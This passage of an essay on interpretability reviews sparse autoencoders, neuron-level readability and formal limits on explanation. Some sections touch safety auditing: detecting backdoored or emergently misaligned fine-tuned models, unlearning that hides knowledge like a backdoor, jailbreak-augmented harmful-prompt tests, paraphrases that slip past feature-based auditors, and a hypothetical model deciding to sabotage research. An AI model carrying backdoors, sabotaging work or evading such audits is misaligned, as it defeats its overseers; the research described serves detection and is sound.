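Sparse codes made word vectors easier to read before anyone applied such codes to large language models. One kind of test shows people the words that score highest on one dimension, plus one word that doesn't belong, and asks them to find the word that doesn't belong. Klindt and colleagues report that in 2012 Murphy and colleagues raised people's precision on such a test from 46% to 92% by replacing ordinary dimensions with sparse ones. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues raised accuracy from 57% to 71%.

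In the best-known success with a language model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, May 2024). They built dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

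Many of the features had clear meanings. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to neuroscience and a third to bridges, tunnels and other transport infrastructure. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. One responded to both code with security flaws and abstract discussion of such flaws. Changing a feature's strength often changed the model's behaviour in line with the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception and sycophancy, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

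Like the J-space, these features count against the claim that every distributed code is opaque, but they were not a complete list of the model's features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features probably includes the inactive ones. Templeton and colleagues considered the set incomplete and said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured what the model computes.

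### Good scores with the wrong features

Without a list of the true features, researchers judge a dictionary by indirect scores. One is explained variance. For another, they replace an activation with its reconstruction, let the model continue from there and measure how much worse it predicts text. For a third, they ask a language model to label each feature, then test how well the label predicts when the feature is active.

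*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. In the substitution test, these nearly random versions did about as well as fully trained ReLU autoencoders and sometimes better. Versions with completely frozen random directions did only modestly worse. A small loss of performance after substitution is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own directions. A large loss would still show that the reconstruction had dropped something the model needed.

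*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The data contained definite features, so the failure counts against the autoencoders and their training. We can infer little from it about whether a better method could separate the same data.

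The labels can also mislead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia, a family of open language models, and from versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of features scored similarly on reconstruction and on how well their labels worked.

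A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, just as the untrained layers of ELMo still carried information about grammar. A feature that responds to a single word can therefore get an accurate label whether or not the network has been trained. That label describes the text and may not reflect anything training added. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. Their finding is a problem for the scoring methods, and it would also arise for a network with one neuron per word.

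### Comparisons with plain probes

Researchers can use practical tasks to test dictionaries without knowing the true features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the negative results that contributed to their team's change of direction. They wanted to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model, was asking for something harmful. They expected a classifier built on a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe that could use the whole activation.

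They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. To make the test harder, they attached jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and kept some kinds of jailbreak out of the training data. They also made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to repeat the text in capital letters.

The linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar prompts. Fitting the training data well took a classifier that used about 20 of the autoencoder's features, since no single feature was enough. These classifiers did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the classifiers and the probe.

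The reconstruction itself lost information. When the team trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, the ranking score fell by only 0.2 percentage points on familiar test prompts but by 4.8 on unfamiliar ones. Explained variance would not have revealed this loss, because it weights each part of an activation by its size rather than its usefulness.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each task they used validation data to choose the best method, first from five ordinary kinds of probe and then from a set that also included probes on autoencoder features. With plenty of balanced data, the feature-based probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered the average score on new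 examples. Adding them also made no meaningful improvement when data was scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

Probes built on dictionary features did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data, and one case shows why. The task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had a ranking score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on sentences translated into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase itself. So not every dictionary provides multilingual features like those found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

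An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a small advantage for autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage when they let the feature-based probes combine information from every token in a prompt. The share of tasks on which these probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens. The researchers recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative.

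These failures are poor evidence for architectural opacity, because linear probes did well on the same distributed activations, which means a single weighted sum could extract the information. Either the dictionary lacked the right features, or the concept was not a combination of a few features. Smith and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. "Harmful intent" depends partly on the values of whoever labels the prompts, so a model may have no compact feature for it. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect dictionary might give a probe only a small advantage, since the probe already learns from the labels what to detect.

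Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in other data sets, but found them again with an ordinary probe by looking at the text that activated it most. A probe still requires a labelled data set, which a search for unknown hidden motives would not have.

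### Features that change under paraphrase

A reading of what a sentence means to a model should survive a change of wording. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with autoencoders and transcoders for five small open-weight models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym from the WordNet database, replaced all the content words, or had a language model rewrite the sentence. They then compared the 20 strongest features before and after, using the Jaccard index:

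J = (features in both lists) / (features in either list)

Two lists of 20 that share s features give J = s/(40 − s), so an index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 survived. The researchers looked for paraphrases that changed the features as much as possible, so the figures below, averaged over layers, describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

| Model and tool | One synonym | All content words | Rewritten sentence |
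|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the leading example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen concerned microbes. When the request was reworded, they concerned workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

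Ladner and Althoff point out that the model itself may be fragile. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym replacements. If the model processes two sentences differently, an accurate reading should differ too. Some replacements may also have changed the meaning, because a synonym in a database may fit only one sense of a word. A cleaner test would count only paraphrases that leave the model's output almost unchanged.

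Part of the instability seems to come from the tools. GPT-2's transcoder kept far more of its features than its autoencoder did under the same kinds of paraphrase. The two tools were applied to different parts of the network, so the model could still account for some of the difference. In Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder kept more, so neither tool is more stable in general.

To separate the tool's errors from the model's, the researchers measured how badly the tool can misrepresent the model. They took the activations that a set of paraphrases produces, enclosed them in a continuous region, and used verification software to prove a limit on the reconstruction error anywhere inside it. For autoencoders, the condition was

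|hᵢ − ĥᵢ| ≤ δ for every number i in every activation in the region

The gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in the later ones. The researchers then retrained an autoencoder for layer 6 to keep its error small across whole regions, not only at the activations in the training data. The proven limit on its error fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used 81% fewer features, with an average of 13.9 active at a time. GPT-2 had not changed, so most of the original limit came from how researchers had trained the autoencoder.

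The remedy improved the readings much less. Of the 20 strongest features, the researchers could prove that only two or three would survive every replacement in the region, which they attribute mainly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself. They cannot yet combine their single-layer proofs into a proof for a whole model. They also warn that a faithful dictionary can still be too small to contain a feature for something dangerous.

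### Different dictionaries from the same activations

If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means identical.

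Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for dictionaries of 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even when the researchers trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore misses readable features that another would have found.

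Agreement depends partly on the autoencoder's design. It was higher among autoencoders trained with the ReLU and penalty described above than among TopK ones, and it rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which is not convex and so has many local solutions where training can stop. They conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses.

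Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement matters less than these percentages imply. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in 75% of the others, although they matched features more loosely and used smaller dictionaries. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never.

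The unstable features were also less important. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features from the reconstructions and put the results back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they are active. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their descriptions mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

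Although the individual directions changed from one run to the next, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Different sets of directions can describe the same region equally well. On this account, the instability arises largely because researchers look for individual directions where the model has only a region. But the region was large, with the unstable features taking up around 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions by the researchers' measure of effective dimension, so identifying it still leaves much unknown about what it contains.

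### Circles and curved surfaces

A region with no preferred directions can still have a readable shape. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, so that day j has the activation

(cos(360°·j/7), sin(360°·j/7))

Two numbers represent all seven days as points on a circle, and the model can find the day three days later by rotating a point three sevenths of the way around. A single direction can't capture this. Along Tuesday's direction, the reading is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, −0.22 for Sunday and Thursday, and −0.90 for Friday and Saturday.

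An autoencoder can still rebuild the circle. If it subtracts 0.62 from the reading and applies a ReLU, it gets a feature that is active only for Tuesday, and seven such features cover the week. Each feature's label would be correct, but the list of labels would not show that the days form a cycle or how the model adds to them.

The problem is worse for a quantity that varies continuously, because there is no right number of pieces to divide it into. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points spread around a circle. The autoencoders could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc. A larger dictionary may therefore use its extra features to divide common shapes more finely instead of representing rare concepts, so dictionary size is a poor measure of how many of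 a model's concepts researchers have found. The arbitrary boundaries between arcs could also explain some of the disagreement between random seeds.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found the same kind of fragmentation, with curved surfaces split across many local and partly redundant features. The dictionary as a whole retains the information about the shape, but examining one feature at a time doesn't reveal it. The study recommends methods that look for whole shapes, and tools that treat groups of features as units.

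The difficulty here comes from assuming that each concept has one direction. A better autoencoder of the same kind would still have this problem, because even a perfect set of seven day features would hide the cycle. Distributing the circle across many units doesn't make it harder to read. Even if its plane runs through all 4,096 units, someone who has found the plane needs only one angle to tell which day the model is representing.

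Surfaces that take many numbers to describe would be harder to read, because finding one would take more data and nobody could draw it or sum it up with a single angle. Shi and colleagues report evidence from trained language models both for quantities that lie along curves and for concepts that span several dimensions, but this evidence does not establish how common either is. If much of what autoencoders fail to reconstruct were simple curves, researchers could read it with better tools. The case for architectural opacity would be much stronger if it were surfaces with hundreds of dimensions that the model used and nobody could simplify.

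## Whether individual neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to make little sense. If neurons are readable after all, researchers can study a network directly and avoid the errors that come from training a second one.

### How neurons got a bad name

Some of the first neurons researchers examined in image networks matched recognisable concepts. Researchers later found many that responded strongly to several apparently unrelated things, and called them polysemantic. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

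Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable. In 2023, a project at OpenAI used one language model to write and score descriptions of another's neurons. Cammarata, who started the project, said that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" and proposed sparse features as a possible way around it.

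Some neurons were easier to read. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only k neurons, and varied k to see how many neurons a model used to represent each property. Early layers used combinations of neurons, but middle layers seemed to have single neurons for some broad properties of a text, such as its language.

Superposition became the leading explanation for mixed neurons. But as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one possible cause. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents concept A at (0.71, 0.71) and concept B at (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but this is not superposition because the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere.

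### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most mixed neurons. Superposition would save space by combining concepts that rarely interfere, and these could be unrelated. Cammarata thinks a neuron instead starts with one pattern and branches into related ones, a process he calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", later responded to "diy" as well, and eventually responded to the phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never side by side. Following the neuron through training makes the connection clear, but someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

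Cammarata also reinterprets older evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature this way so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

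For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, so the audit treated each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so between 65,000 and 130,000 poles remain unexplained. Some of these may represent what Barez and colleagues call machine-specific concepts, which are coherent and reusable but may have no natural description in human terms.

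Cammarata considers the 90% a rough guide because it depends on the thresholds chosen. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people related to him. Whether these count as one concept depends on how weak an activation the audit ignores and how broad a concept may be. Software can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The audit tool found unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons showed no arbitrary mixing.

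A bigger difficulty is that a resourceful judge can find a connection between almost any two things. If a V shape is enough to connect cats and cars, it also connects funnels and flying geese. A fair audit would mix pairs of meanings from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, and ask judges whether each pair was related without telling them which kind it was. If they called most of the pairs from different neurons related too, the 90% would mean little.

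A neuroscience study shows the risk of skipping such controls. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) recalls this study and points out that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

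### What one neuron adds

In most current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here h is the residual stream after the usual rescaling, and g and u are vectors of learned weights. SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth version of ReLU, so it is close to x when x is large and positive and close to zero when x is large and negative. The first factor therefore works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines whether a is positive or negative. The neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where w is a learned vector that is the same for every input.

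Even if every neuron has one clear meaning, the neurons' outputs overlap in the residual stream. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, but the stream has only 5,120 dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons write to it cannot all be orthogonal. Readable neurons would therefore not show that models lack superposition, but they would let researchers avoid some of it. An autoencoder trained on the stream has to separate contributions that the network has already added together, while recording the neurons captures each neuron's contribution before the network adds it to the rest.

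### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) tested Goodfire's view in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They identified three ways neurons could have turned out to be unreadable: single neurons might rarely have identifiable effects, each might fire strongly on too wide a range of inputs for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

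They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In this model, the chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer, and a shared expert also processes every token.

To see how many neurons matter at once, the researchers kept the strongest 320 activations in the chosen experts at each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss (the average of −log p for the correct next token) rose by 2.9%. If the loss rose from 2 to 2.058, for example, the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

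But an average can hide severe damage to a few predictions. The same rise would occur if 99% of tokens were unaffected and each of the rest became about 330 times less likely. Removing weak activations could therefore barely affect ordinary text and still destroy a rare behaviour that a safety researcher cares about.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar patterns of cause and effect into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For instance, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Judging a neuron by its causes and effects is less subjective than asking whether the texts that activate it seem related, though someone still has to decide how similar two patterns must be to count as one mode.

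Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. The researchers gave the descriptions to a language model and tested them in three ways.

| Test | What the description has to do | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predict the neuron's activation at each token | Switching the neuron off | 73% of the restorable damage undone |
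| Synthesis | Guide the writing of text that fires the neuron | The highest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | A higher activation |

The detection test is the easiest. A vague description may be enough to tell passages about Colorado from random text, because hardly any random passages mention Colorado. Using passages about Utah instead of random text would show whether the description was precise.

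Simulation is more demanding because the strength of the activation matters too. The score is

(L_off − L_sim) / (L_off − L_best)

where L_off is the loss with the neuron switched off, L_sim is the loss with the predicted activations in its place, and L_best is the loss if a simulation undid as much damage as the researchers considered possible. Suppose that switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and that a simulation could undo at most 0.008 of this. A score of 73% would then mean that the description undid about 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The figure also applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

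Successful synthesis shows that the description names something that drives the neuron, because the new text activates it more strongly than any passage in a very large corpus. It can't show that the description is complete. Text about Colorado could activate the Colorado neuron more strongly than any passage in the corpus even if the description left out the neuron's response to tornadoes.

The three tests support a claim about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and that descriptions are also most precise there. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

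Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI considered buying the company after its own staff struggled to understand how its AI caused security breaches. It also reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

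### Facts spread over readable neurons

Two researchers outside Goodfire reached similar conclusions later in November, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire. They examined three reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, and facts are spread over many neurons.

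Most earlier descriptions of neurons were based on the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at the vector w that a neuron adds to the residual stream, and used the J-lens to find the words it makes more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the author is John, but the inputs are otherwise unrelated. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely at its negative pole, where it adds −w. An earlier method's automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

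In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Many neurons that looked polysemantic from their inputs may therefore have a consistent effect. But the effect alone doesn't explain the computation either. Someone who saw only that a neuron had added "John" would have to trace what made it fire to learn whether the model was representing passwords or the Bible.

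Shone and Dunlap tested whether the meanings of neurons' outputs change between layers by adding those outputs at other layers. If each layer used its own code, a vector that meant "John" in layer 28 would mean something else in layer 20. They found that outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is plausible because every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream.

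The third objection matters most for the claim that distributed codes are opaque. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

A fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. In a simplified example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", which scores 4 points above the next candidate. Eight neurons each contribute 0.5 points to this lead. One responds to famous towers, another to France, another to European capitals, and so on. Switching off any one of them leaves a lead of 3.5 points, so the answer stays the same, and a researcher looking for a single "Eiffel Tower neuron" would not find one. But each of the eight has a recognizable meaning, and together they account for the whole lead.

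This is much closer to Olah's compositional code than to Ramsey and colleagues' description of Network A, in which no part stood for anything by itself. However, the method produces some of the match between neurons and facts. A neuron that helps produce "Paris" will often make Paris-related words more likely, and the J-lens measures that effect. Neurons that contribute through an intermediate idea, such as France, are better evidence that the model's route to the fact is readable.

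### Detecting harmful text and hidden behaviour

Readable neurons might still be less useful than simpler tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on their descriptions, their J-lens words and the passages that activate them. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

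Trained classifiers have the advantage over neurons when good labels exist, just as they do over autoencoder features. Neurons need no labels or further training, so they are more attractive when nobody has examples of the behaviour. When Shone and Dunlap added neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, the vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Their most relevant tests for hidden motives compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, and others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. The tests also covered subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning seems to reuse functions that neurons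 acquired earlier, so an auditor can often interpret a changed neuron by looking at what it did before.

Neurons also helped Shone and Dunlap examine public models that had gone through various "unlearning" methods, which were meant to make them forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A test that only asked the model questions could miss this, because the model gives wrong answers whether the knowledge is hidden or removed.

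### Text unlike the sample

Any description of a neuron depends on the text that researchers used to study it. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of the same neuron changed with the dataset. A neuron that seems to respond only to Colorado in encyclopaedia articles might do something else in computer code or when a user is trying to trick the model.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's work, argues that safety depends on such unfamiliar cases. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and strings that are known to make models behave strangely. Another suggestion is to give the model observations from a randomly generated environment whose patterns it has to learn from the prompt. No training document could have taught it those patterns, so a neuron's usual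 meaning might not help explain what it does there.

The same post proposes that a reader should learn more from an explanation than from the prompt. A label for the Colorado neuron will often fail this test, since anyone can see that a prompt mentions Colorado. An explanation that reveals a fine-tuned model's hidden behaviour passes, because the behaviour may be absent from every prompt the auditor has seen.

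Other networks may also be less readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. This is only weak evidence about modern language models. Cammarata found a retrained version of InceptionV1 far easier to read, and blames much of the apparent mixing in old image models on their design.

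### How many neurons an explanation needs

Even if every neuron has a clear label, a person has to combine many labels to explain one prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring what share of its neurons each model had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep was still about 20 times as high.

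| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the test. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so an allowed rise of 2.9% is smaller for them in absolute terms. The general conclusion probably still holds, because the numbers are so large that reading the 286,000 labels for a single token, at one second each, would take more than three days.

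Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also looks less impressive once the shared expert is included. Goodfire's rule left that expert whole, so the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% of them were enough.

The router may make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. A neuron inside an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, and these may already be similar. In two other models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard algorithm. The neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so the sorting accounted for much of the effect. The researchers have not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

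The neurons could still have clear meanings, since a model could need 286,000 perfectly readable neurons. The post's title therefore goes further than its results, and the team plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90%. The results do show that having readable neurons doesn't solve the problem of size. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who criticised Cammarata's essay, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. His estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

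Narrow tasks often need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. On subject–verb agreement, explanations built from neurons were as compact and faithful as those built from features. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out base-10 addition.

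*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for such groups automatically. A group is necessary for a prediction if removing it substantially changes the model's probabilities. It is sufficient if removing all the other MLP neurons in the same layers barely changes the probabilities. The study measures these changes with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

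Six neurons in six layers were necessary for choosing "an" over other words. Removing them produced a median divergence of 4.99, enough to lower a 100% probability of "an" to about 0.7%. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that are always active, and removing the rest of the MLP computation in those layers produced a median divergence of only 0.053, enough to lower it to about 95%. The attention heads and the other layers still ran as usual, so the ten neurons are not the whole mechanism.

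A catalogue of such groups could be much shorter than a list of neurons, and the groups in this study covered a substantial fraction of prompts. But choosing "an" depends mostly on the word that follows it. A decision to sabotage a research project could involve a great many groups, and anyone interpreting it would have to understand how they interact.

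## What the formal limits on explanation prove

Explaining how groups of neurons interact means proposing an algorithm and claiming that the network carries it out. The informal arguments from complexity and irreducibility suggest that such claims must fail, but prove nothing about any particular kind of explanation. Other researchers have proved theorems about four difficulties: an explanation may fit too easily, have equally good alternatives, take too long to find, or be too long to read.

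### Explanations that fit any network

Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm by intervening on the network. Suppose the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the results. Given A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. If the network stores whether the first pair matches, a researcher should be able to change the answer to yes by replacing that value with the one from a run on D, E, F, G, where the first pair differs.

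The researcher first has to find the value in the activations, using an alignment map φ. This is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation h in new coordinates, with one or more coordinates for each variable in the algorithm. The test then has three steps:

1. Compute z = φ(h).
2. Replace the variable's coordinates in z with their values from the other run.
3. Compute h′ = φ⁻¹(z) and let the network continue from h′.

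The map's score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Most researchers have used only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that for any network N and any algorithm A that meet five conditions, some φ makes

N(x, swap) = A(x, swap)

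for every input x and every swap between runs. The conditions are:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
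5. The network and the algorithm give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof relies on there being more real numbers than inputs. The inputs can be listed, so the activations that occur can be listed too, which leaves almost all possible vectors unused. Sutter and colleagues choose φ so that each coordinate has a different value for every activation that occurs. A single coordinate then identifies the whole input, and therefore the value that any variable in the algorithm should have. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs and usually produces a combination that no input produces, so Sutter and colleagues are free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. They choose an unused activation from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires, and repeat the construction at each layer.

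A map built this way itself contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to output them. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, so the researchers tested whether such maps can be learned in practice.

They first trained a small three-layer network on the task with the two pairs. With linear maps, the algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the matches. With a flexible non-linear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent evidence of location disappeared. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

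The second test used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the two names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The untrained models can't do the task, so they don't meet the fifth condition. The map must have supplied the solution, as a large probe can when it memorises random tags.

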